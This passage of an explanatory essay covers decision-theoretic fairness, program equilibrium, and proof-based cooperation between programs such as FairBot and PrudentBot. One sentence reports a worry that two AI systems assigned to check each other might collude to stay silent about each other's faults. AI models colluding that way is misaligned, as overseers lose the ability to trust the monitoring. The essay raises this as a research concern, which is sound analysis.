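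*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses the same kind of symmetry to defend functional decision theory. If one trickster puts a million dollars in a box only for people who follow causal decision theory, another could do the same only for people who follow functional decision theory. The essay proposes giving each possible problem a weight and adding up each theory's weighted scores. Opposite problems with equal weights cancel out, so the remaining problems determine which theory is better. The essay compares this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that no method of learning beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. People can still learn because the problems they meet are not a uniform sample of all problems.

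That is a good reason to think about which problems are likely, but it also undermines the cancellation, because a rigged problem may be more likely than its mirror image. Equal weights are reasonable for imaginary tricksters, about whom we know nothing, but we know more about the people who might build an inspector. We can easily imagine someone destroying a paperclip maximiser's output out of fear, but it is much harder to imagine someone destroying the output of everyone except paperclip maximisers.

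Cancellation also wouldn't make Arbital's strong form true as stated, because the enthusiast still fails the payment test wherever the first inspector is present. Equal odds would support only the weaker claim that wanting U is no disadvantage on average.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

Decision theorists have had a similar dispute since the 1970s. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of causal decision theory, answered in 1978 that irrational people will get rich if someone good at predicting behaviour pays richly for irrationality. David Lewis, another defender, named his 1981 article "Why Ain'cha Rich?" after the taunt. He answered that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people.

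The paperclip enthusiast could also give Lewis's answer, and with more justification, because no policy would let it keep its paperclips. A two-boxer could have had the million by being disposed to take one box, while still wanting money just as much.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a decision theory should be judged by its success on fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to the agent's choice and ignores the reasoning behind it. A problem in which someone shoots everyone who follows functional decision theory is unfair. The inspector's treatment of the enthusiast is also unfair, since the hireling can do the same things and keep its paperclips.

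### Fair problems that defeat any theory

Even a fair problem can be rigged against a particular theory. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) constructs such a problem for an arbitrary decision theory, XDT. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

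Whatever XDT is, some rival can beat it. If XDT recommends only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it recommends only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits either, the opaque box is empty, so a rival that always recommends the transparent box does at least as well and may do better.

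A version with ten boxes works even against agents that choose at random. The organiser calculates how likely a follower of XDT is to take each box and puts a prize in the box it is least likely to take. The follower then has at most a one-in-ten chance of winning, while a rival that does the same calculation can win every time.

Whoever sets up Skalse's boxes needs to work out what XDT recommends, but doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows. Any two agents that take the same box get the same amount. The philosopher James Joyce, according to Skalse, defends two-boxing by arguing that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor gives them better options. That defence doesn't work in Skalse's problem, because everyone has the same options. It does work for the paperclip enthusiast, whose options are worse than the hireling's.

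Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories do not face the same problem, even though their surroundings are identical. An agent that knows which theory it follows may be able to predict its own choice, so two agents with different theories can expect different outcomes. If we may compare only agents with identical beliefs, the counterexample fails. But this rule would also forbid some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that knows it will take one box can infer that the box is probably full.

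Another possible reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the other one. But an agent who follows a rival theory and takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how that could make sense unless the two agents face different problems.

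*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post about a forerunner of functional decision theory, asks whether such problems are unfair in a way that Newcomb's problem isn't. It also asks which kind of predictor agents are more likely to meet, the same question the two inspectors raised.

Benja Fallenstein made the argument more precise using provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about provability. In this framework, a problem is fair if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For any theory that fits the framework, Fallenstein constructed an "evil" problem whose outcomes depend on what the theory would do in it. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action as the theory, and the best outcome if it takes any other. The problem is fair by this definition, so no theory in the framework can do best on every fair problem.

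Fallenstein also found a more encouraging result for updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory. In one version, the agent looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then for a proof that some action leads to the second-best, and so on, and takes the first action it finds. On every provably fair problem, this agent would do as well as any agent can if it had a certain true statement as an extra axiom. That statement can be a list of which action leads to which outcome. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* adds that the agent can match a particular rival on such a problem if it can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets.

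The two results are compatible because an agent with a new axiom is a slightly different agent. It can solve the evil problem designed for the old one, but it has an evil problem of its own. The encouraging result also doesn't cover some simple problems in which the environment predicts the agent's action by looking for a proof.

Still, it shows an important difference between evil problems and the goal inspector. An agent that loses a provably fair problem would do better if it had the right fact as an axiom. Even a complete list of what each of its actions leads to wouldn't help the enthusiast, because every action leads to zero paperclips.

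### Who decides what is fair?

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness is "tailored to FDT". Schwarz had refereed their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. He argues that people can disagree about what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on an agent's behaviour. Evidential decision theorists would say an outcome depends on behaviour if the behaviour is evidence about it, and by that standard their own theory often does best. Causal decision theorists would say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Newcomb's problem is fair and functional decision theory wins only if the condition is read in a special way.

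Schwarz also imagines someone who gives terrible options to agents that follow functional decision theory and great ones to causal agents. An engineer who expected this would be wise to build a causal agent. A commenter on his essay replied that no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it, so the example hardly counts against functional decision theory in particular. That seems right if we are asking which theory is correct, but it doesn't help the engineer, who needs to know which punishers are actually around. Schwarz adds that changing what an agent cares about can achieve some of what a new decision theory would. For example, a causal agent with a strong enough sense of pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

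The philosopher William MacAskill made the related complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that it is unclear what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they say their theory gets the most utility, because they could be assessing single acts, whole agents or ways of making decisions. The distinction matters a lot in one of his examples, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor with a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. She would not have put it there if she had expected the agent to take the left box.

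Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, and MacAskill thinks this is absurd when the agent can see the bomb. He is clearly right about the act itself, since paying $100 is much better than burning to death. But if we assess agents before the prediction, one disposed to take the left box does better on average than one disposed to pay, unless it values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. It saves $100 almost every time and dies once in a trillion trillion cases.

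The same ambiguity affects the paperclip enthusiast. Once it faces the inspector, it does as well as it can, so we can't fault its choices. But someone who wanted paperclips and knew about the inspector would be foolish to build an enthusiast.

There may be no neutral definition of fairness, but we can choose one to suit the question. If we want to know whether having paperclips as a goal makes an agent reason badly, we should exclude the inspector, just as we would ignore a bribed referee when judging who plays chess better. But to predict how many paperclips the agent will make, we have to include any inspectors it is likely to meet.

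### Motives as evidence about conduct

Most people who look into others' motives are not much like the inspector. An employer who asks why someone wants a job usually wants to know how that person would behave in it. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses hiring as an everyday example of prediction, in which an applicant gets the job only if the employer expects them not to slack off or cause trouble. The essay adds that people constantly leak information about the rules they follow, sometimes by writing blog posts saying that they give in to blackmail.

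We can test whether someone uses a motive only as evidence by asking what they would do if they already knew how the agent would behave. An employer who knew that a money-minded applicant would work hard would probably hire them, which suggests that the motive mattered only as evidence. The inspector will melt the paperclips even if it knows everything the enthusiast will ever do, so it is responding to the motive itself.

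People who use motives as evidence can still treat agents unfairly by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. MacAskill imagines a Newcomb predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. An English one-boxer would find the box empty, while a Scot with the same policy would find a million dollars. Goals can have the same effect as nationality, as when the driver in the desert leaves behind everyone who cares only about money. Suppose 90 percent of applicants who love the work would be diligent, compared with 60 percent of those who only want the money. An employer who requires an 80 percent chance of diligence will hire everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Of every 100 applicants rejected because they only want the money, 60 would have been diligent.

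If the employer instead gave everyone a month's trial that reliably revealed who was diligent, those 60 would get the job, and ten of every 100 applicants who love the work would no longer get it. The applicants' goals would then affect how the employer treated them only through how they worked. A trial wouldn't help the enthusiast who faces the inspector.

Some people care about motives for their own sake. Someone might be upset to learn that a friend was a paid actor, even one who would never have stopped acting. A religious persecutor might punish a secret belief that never changed what the believer did. These cases are closer to the inspector's, although the motive may still matter partly as a sign of what the person would do if circumstances changed.

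The symmetry argument is especially weak when people use motives as evidence. It works only if employers who prefer applicants likely to steal are as common as employers who avoid them, and very few employers prefer them, because theft costs employers money. The factory owner in Lyon who read the program's goal and cut the power was probably worried about what it would do next, and few owners would cut the power because a program valued paperclips too little.

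## Program equilibrium: cooperation between programs that can compare their texts

In the cases so far, only the predictor or inspector could read the other party. Game theorists have also studied agents that can read each other. Suppose Tanya and Cinque each write a computer program to choose their move in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives the other's text as input, then cooperates or defects. This is called a program game. Two programs form a program equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

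Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea to Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, discussed an older argument that two fully rational players should cooperate. According to this argument, the players are alike and in the same position, so they will make the same decision. They will get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so they should cooperate. The argument assumes that the players are alike, which a program can check by reading its opponent's text.

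Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He had in mind programs that act on a shared computer for different users, such as two programmers who must each decide whether to open some of their disk space to the public. He pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the players were language models that submitted their strategies as Python code.

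### The matching program

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma has one rule: if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate, and otherwise defect.

Suppose Cinque submits this program. If Tanya submits it too, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and she gets 3. If she submits anything else, the texts differ and Cinque's program defects, so she gets 0 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects. She therefore can't gain by switching, and by the same reasoning neither can Cinque. This makes two copies of the program a program equilibrium, in which the players cooperate in a game they play only once. Defecting still strictly dominates cooperating in the original game, where Tanya's move can't affect Cinque's, but cooperation is possible here because her choice of program affects what his program does.

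A program can compare another program's text with its own by using a trick called quining. It stores a template of its text with a gap in it, and rebuilds the whole text by putting the template into the gap. It can't just store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) describes Howard's program, which was written in BASIC, a simple programming language, and printed "Same Program" when its input was identical to itself and "Different Program" otherwise. Tennenholtz avoided the problem of self-copying by using a language with a built-in name for a program's own text. The language also has no loops, so every program is sure to finish.

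Wärneryd (2009) proved in *Observable Strategies* that no game exists in which players see each other's strategies directly and a strategy can respond to the other player's strategies in every possible way. A strategy would then be a rule that assigns a move to each strategy the opponent might have. With two moves and ten strategies, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such rules, so the list of ten would be incomplete. Lengthening the list only creates more rules to add, and an infinite list is incomplete for the same reason. Using programs avoids this problem because each program is a finite text, and most of the possible rules don't correspond to any program.

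### Which payoffs the players can reach

Tennenholtz extended the result from the prisoner's dilemma to games in general, proving that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players could get it by each independently choosing a move or a random mixture of moves. It is individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. Similar theorems hold for games that the same players repeat indefinitely, where they can punish a defection in later rounds. A program can punish a defection within a single round because it reads the other program before it moves.

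The first half of the proof for two players starts with any payoffs that meet both conditions and has both players submit the same text. The text sets out each player's part in producing those payoffs and the strategy for holding each player down to their minimax value. Each program checks which player it is acting for and whether the two texts match. If they match, it plays that player's part. If they don't, it uses the minimax strategy against the other player. Anyone who switches to a different program therefore gets at most their minimax value, which is no better than what they had.

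The second half of the proof shows that no program equilibrium gives any other payoffs. The payoffs must be feasible because each program outputs a move or an independent mixture of moves. They must also be individually rational. John von Neumann proved that each player in a two-player game has a mixture of moves that secures at least their minimax value, whatever the opponent does. A player who was getting less could therefore do better by switching to a program that ignores its input and plays this mixture. This works even if the opponent's program reads the probabilities, because it still can't tell which move will be drawn.

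In Tanya and Cinque's game, each player's minimax value is 1. Three of the many possible equilibria are:

| Average payoffs (Tanya, Cinque) | What happens if the texts match | Most that a player can get by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Both cooperate | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Both defect | 1 |
| 4, 1.5 | Tanya's program cooperates half the time, and Cinque's always cooperates | 1 |

In the lopsided case, Tanya gets 3 half the time and 5 half the time, which averages 4. Cinque gets 3 or 0, which averages 1.5, but he would get no more than 1 by submitting any other program. If Tanya's program cooperated only a third of the time, she would average 4⅓ and he would average exactly 1. She can't get 5, because he would then get 0 and could do better with a program that always defects.

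Programs that can read each other can therefore cooperate, but cooperation isn't the only reasonable result. Two programs that ignore their input and always defect are also an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium of the program game. Players who both want to cooperate can also fail to agree on the terms. If Tanya submits the text that would give her 4 and Cinque submits the text that would give him 4, the texts don't match, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. Better reasoning won't necessarily help them, because nothing in the game determines whose text they should use.

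Duclaux and colleagues also studied populations of programs in which the more successful ones become more common. They found that such a population can settle on cooperation and that it cooperated more when programs could learn more about each other. This gives some reason to expect cooperation where programs have time to adapt, but less reason to expect it between two programs that are new to each other and meet only once.

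Tennenholtz's theorem also leaves out some attractive bargains, because his players randomise separately. In one of Wärneryd's examples, two players each choose move A or move B. They get nothing if they choose the same move. If they choose different moves, the one who chose B gets 2 and the other gets 1. If a shared coin decided who got the 2, they would average 1.5 each. With separate coins, the most they can average on equal terms is 0.75 each. Wärneryd found that the strategies themselves can serve as the shared coin. Each player secretly picks one of two strategies at random, and each strategy responds to which one the other player picked. One player gets the 2 if the picks match and the other gets it if they don't, so neither can change the odds alone.

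### The trouble with comparing texts

The matching program defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even trivially. Howard noticed that a few added spaces would be enough to cause defection, although in most programming languages they don't change what the program does. McAfee and Howard each designed a matching program, McAfee's as a formula in a branch of mathematical logic and Howard's in BASIC. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two would have defected against each other. They call this kind of program CliqueBot and compare a world full of them to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

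A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but every programmer would then have to anticipate all the other programs. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama designed a program that recognises a whole family of similar programs, but also proved that such a program can't recognise the members of other such families.

It would be more natural to cooperate with any program that behaves in the same way, but no general method can decide this for every pair of programs. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore proposed a much simpler language, in which a program is a small decision tree with a condition on each branch, such as "cooperate if the other player cooperates". They call an outcome coherent if every move in it satisfies the condition attached to that move. A computer can test for coherence with model checking, a standard technique for verifying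 a system's properties. Conditions that mean the same thing have the same effect, even if they are worded differently.

When each program's move depends on the other's, there may be several coherent outcomes, or none. Suppose Tanya's program cooperates exactly when Cinque's does, and his cooperates exactly when hers does. Then both cooperating and both defecting are coherent outcomes. If his program instead cooperates exactly when hers defects, no outcome is coherent. Van der Hoek and colleagues don't consider this a problem, since ordinary games can also have several equilibria. But LaVictoire and colleagues object that the approach doesn't give an algorithm, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to run the programs, because each one has to make some move. Later designs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, or if they run it and find that it does. Oesterheld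 showed that several of these cooperate with one another, though none of them cooperates with CliqueBot.

### Agents with different goals

The matching program doesn't refer to what either player wants. If the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser from the earlier prisoner's dilemma both submit it, each gets three million of what it wants instead of one million. A philanthropist who planned to sell the paperclips to buy malaria nets, or a hireling who earned a wage for each paperclip, could submit the same text and would get the same treatment. The paperclip maximiser therefore passes the payment test here, as it did in environments that read only policies.

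This assumes that the submitted text leaves out the player's goal. Suppose each machine submits its own complete code, including the matching rule and a line that names its final goal. The paperclip maximiser's code now differs from the staple maximiser's by one word, so they defect against each other, while two identical paperclip maximisers cooperate. The rule now sorts opponents by their goals, although it would also lead them to defect if their code differed only by a stray space. The machines can avoid this by each submitting a short separate program to play for them, if the rules of the game allow it.

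Goals still matter in another way, because they determine the payoffs and therefore how much the players can gain from cooperating. The extreme case is a paperclip maximiser that meets an anti-agent whose only goal is to have as few paperclips as possible. If the maximiser's payoff is x, the anti-agent's is −x. Let v be the maximiser's minimax value. It follows from von Neumann's result that the anti-agent's minimax value is −v. Individual rationality then requires both

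x ≥ v and −x ≥ −v,

so x can only be v. However much of each other's code they read, two agents with strictly opposed goals get exactly their minimax values.

For example, suppose each machine chooses left or right, and a factory makes a million paperclips if they choose the same side and none if they don't. The maximiser's minimax value is half a million paperclips, and it averages that many in equilibrium, just as it would if neither machine could read the other. The staple maximiser was a much better partner because both machines preferred another outcome to mutual defection.

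The maximiser does badly against the anti-agent because of what it wants, but a hireling paid for each paperclip would do just as badly, since the anti-agent opposes paperclips no matter who makes them or why. The inspector, by contrast, melted the enthusiast's paperclips but not the hireling's. Opposition from other agents can make a goal hard to achieve, as can a shortage of wire, without penalising an agent for having that goal.

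Programs can also make extortion easier. Suppose Cinque again has the button, and pressing it leaves Tanya with −10 and him with nothing. A result in which she gets 0 and he gets 5 then becomes individually rational. They reach it if both submit a program that has Tanya cooperate and Cinque defect when the texts match, and has Cinque press the button when they don't. Once Cinque has submitted this program, Tanya's best reply is to submit it too. Some goals make an agent easier to extort than others. An agent that wants to preserve one particular painting is easier to threaten than one that cares only about distant galaxies, but the same threat works on a guard who is paid to preserve the painting.

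Cooperation between the players may also be bad for everyone else. The prosecutor in the original story would much prefer that both prisoners confess. Duclaux and colleagues similarly worry that two AI systems assigned to check each other might agree to keep quiet about each other's faults. The systems wouldn't need to share a goal to agree, as long as each preferred mutual silence to mutual exposure.

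### Who guarantees the code?

The matching program works only if the text that Cinque's program reads is the program that Tanya will run. If she could display the matching program and secretly run one that defects, she would get 5 and he would get 0. He could foresee this, so he would ignore whatever she displayed, and they would be back in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The players therefore need someone or something to guarantee that the displayed code is the code that runs.

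The objection that this is no longer the prisoner's dilemma is fair, and the people who study program games mostly accept it. Tennenholtz has a shared computer run both programs, though he adds that it need not carry out the chosen moves itself. LaVictoire and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial. Wärneryd notes that players who reported their own strategies would have a reason to lie, and suggests that his model could represent contracts for delegating a decision, or commitments that others can observe. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, mention smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a shared public ledger.

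Players who have a guarantor they both trust may still have reason to use programs instead of a contract, because guaranteeing a program's text is easier than enforcing a contract. A court has to establish what the parties agreed and whether one of them broke the agreement, and then impose a penalty. The guarantor only has to confirm that a particular text is the one that will run, which doesn't require understanding the game or knowing what either player wants.

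The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose a player who tries to swap programs succeeds with probability e, and otherwise the opponent's program reads the real text and defects. When both players would otherwise cooperate, an attempted swap is worth

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e

on average. This is more than the 3 from honest cooperation only if e is greater than one half. The lopsided bargain is more fragile. Cinque gets 1.5 if he is honest. If he secretly defects, he gets 5 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3, so an attempted swap is worth 1 + 2e. He would be tempted whenever e is greater than one quarter.

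People can't display their source code, and Wärneryd doubts that evolution would give them a reliable substitute. If everyone who cooperated with fellow cooperators had a green beard, a green-bearded person who always defected would do better than any of them, and green beards would soon stop signaling cooperation. A program's text doesn't have this weakness as long as the guarantor does its job, because a program that always defects has a different text from one that cooperates with its copies.

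## Cooperation by proving what the other program will do

Oesterheld notes that the matching program's cooperation is brittle because it depends on the wording of the other program's code. A sturdier program would work out what that code will do, for example by searching for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate.

### Proofs about proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite text in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check it. We can use Peano Arithmetic, the best-known formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, to reason about programs and proofs too, because these are texts and any text can be encoded as a number. "Tanya's program cooperates with Cinque's" then becomes a statement about numbers, and so does "Peano Arithmetic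 proves that Tanya's program cooperates with Cinque's".

Logicians write □P for "there is a proof of P". If a system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P") is true whatever P is. We might expect the system to be able to prove this about itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it usually can't. Löb's theorem, which holds for Peano Arithmetic and for stronger systems, is:

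If a system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

So a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P" only when it can also prove P. Suppose P is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "if there is a proof of 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that no such proof exists, and so that the system is consistent, or free of contradictions. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. As Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system like Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

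The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of S, then P." Logicians can construct S with a trick much like the one that lets a program reproduce its own text. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) lists the basic facts about provability that the proof also needs. If a system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement has a proof. If it proves both X and "if X, then Y", it also proves Y. And it can prove both of these facts about itself. Now suppose the system proves □P → P.

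1. If S had a proof, there would be a proof of what S says, which is "if there is a proof of S, then P". There would also be a proof that S has a proof. Together these would give a proof of P.
2. By assumption, the system proves that if P has a proof, then P. So it can prove "if there is a proof of S, then P".
3. That is exactly what S says, so the system has now proved S.
4. The system can therefore prove that S has a proof, and step 2 then gives P.

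*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) retells an example from the logician Raymond Smullyan, in which a cure works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work. His argument holds only for a patient who reasons like a formal system, but it shows that the theorem is useful for statements that become true once someone has established them.

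### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. An idealised FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because this is easy to prove. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because a sound system can't prove that DefectBot cooperates. When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when both programs have a large but finite limit on their proof search.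 All either expected the programs to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that it would be better for both.

Suppose Tanya and Cinque each write a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that Tanya's program cooperates with Cinque's, and let B be the statement that Cinque's cooperates with Tanya's. Peano Arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

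1. □B → A, because Tanya's program cooperates if there is a proof of B. Similarly, □A → B.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), which follows from step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), which follows from steps 2 and 3.

By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof they need and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft.

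The argument for mutual cooperation can't be reversed to show that two FairBots will defect, although mutual defection might seem just as self-consistent because their behaviour would also match. FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof that the other program will cooperate, so a proof that both will defect would not make either of them defect.

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound. They call cooperation robust if it doesn't require the two programs to have the same code. FairBot's cooperation is also robust, and the two programs can even use different formal systems if those systems have enough in common. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same theorem to show that a pair of FairBots is also a program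 equilibrium. A player who switched to a program that defects would get 1 instead of 3, as with the matching program.

The result is awkward for causal decision theory. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so by causal reasoning, Cinque's program should print "defect" and collect 5. But if his program were going to defect, Tanya's FairBot would have found no proof that his would cooperate and would have defected too, so no program ever gets 5 against FairBot.

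### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake and defend their view with a deliberately silly example, in which you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but you know it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. If you cared about the virus as much as about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

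Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- **Cooperation test:** Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The stronger system, called PA+1, is Peano Arithmetic with an extra axiom saying that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to prove that programs like FairBot defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would contradict the fact that DefectBot always defects, so ruling it out requires the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

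The table gives the prisoner's dilemma payoffs when these programs meet, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, whatever the opponent, which determines the results between them. FairBot's results against CooperateBot, DefectBot and itself have already been derived, so only PrudentBot's results remain.

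PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 5. CooperateBot passes the cooperation test but fails the DefectBot test, because it cooperates with DefectBot and a sound proof system can't prove otherwise.

*Against DefectBot.* DefectBot fails the cooperation test, so both programs defect.

PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so FairBot passes that part of PrudentBot's test. Each program will now cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates with it, as with two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again leads both to cooperate.

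*Against itself.* PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that it can prove will cooperate. PA+1 can rule out a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Each copy therefore passes the other's DefectBot test, and both cooperate by the same circular argument as before.

In a population with equal numbers of the four programs, PrudentBot would average 3 per match, FairBot 2.5, DefectBot 2 and CooperateBot 1.5.

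PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent needs some check of this kind to provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Modal agents choose their moves only by what they can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards other, simpler modal agents. Suppose a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return, and CooperateBot provably cooperates with everyone. Since the agent uses no other information, it must treat the two alike and cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

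### Why no program is best

PrudentBot beats the other three programs on average, but it isn't the best program in general. An opponent can cooperate with every program except one, just as an environment that contains an agent's code can be rigged against that agent. Barasz and colleagues observe that a program can reward or punish its opponents for "any arbitrary feature of their code".

Restricting the players to modal agents doesn't solve the problem. If two modal agents ever behave differently towards a modal opponent, there is a third modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 3 against it, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. TrollBot is fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense because it treats opponents according to what they would do, much like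 the evil problems that defeat any given decision theory.

Modal agents also miss some opportunities to exploit other programs. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can therefore defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot toward modal agents and they can't tell the two apart.

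A modal agent can also meet an opponent whose behavior is too hard for it to predict. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants in which the Kth variant's cooperation depends on more than K assumptions about consistency, each stronger than the last. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the Kth variant once K is large enough.

Barasz and colleagues didn't expect anyone to meet TrollBot or JustBot "arising naturally", which is plausible, but no theorem can establish it. Duclaux and colleagues tested how a few hostile programs would affect a population. In their simulations with eight programs, including a version of FairBot, all 1,000 populations became fully cooperative. They then added two trolls, each of which cooperates with every program but one. One troll singled out FairBot and cooperated even with DefectBot, which helped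 DefectBot spread, but 97.5 percent of populations still reached full cooperation. In that setting, being punished for one's identity was a small problem, although a population with more trolls might have fared worse.

### Programs with a limited search

No real computer can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore studied a version of FairBot that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program will cooperate. When k is very small, two of these programs defect against each other because the proof they need is longer than k characters. Critch proved that they cooperate whenever k is above some threshold.

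This needed a new version of Löb's theorem. Suppose a system proves, for every k, that a statement P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the system can prove P(k), and P(k) is true, for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, P(k) is the statement that they cooperate when their limit is k. If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds.

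The proof has to mention the limit, k, and still fit within it. This is possible because even a large number takes few digits to write. In binary, a limit of a thousand characters takes 10 digits, and a limit of a trillion takes 40. The length of the proof grows roughly with the number of digits in k, which is much slower than k itself grows.

Critch assumed that the formal system can describe any computation, write numbers compactly and use abbreviations. The system must also be able to verify its own proofs in a reasonable number of characters, since the argument involves proofs about proofs. In their later paper, Critch and colleagues assumed that verifying a proof of k characters takes at most a constant times k characters.

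Duclaux and colleagues didn't need to assume this. For one particular system, they proved that the work of verification is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the proof, and that this bound is good enough. They checked the whole theory in the proof-checking language Lean. The code is roughly 159,000 lines long, with about 96,000 of those lines devoted to the bound, and language models wrote most of it.

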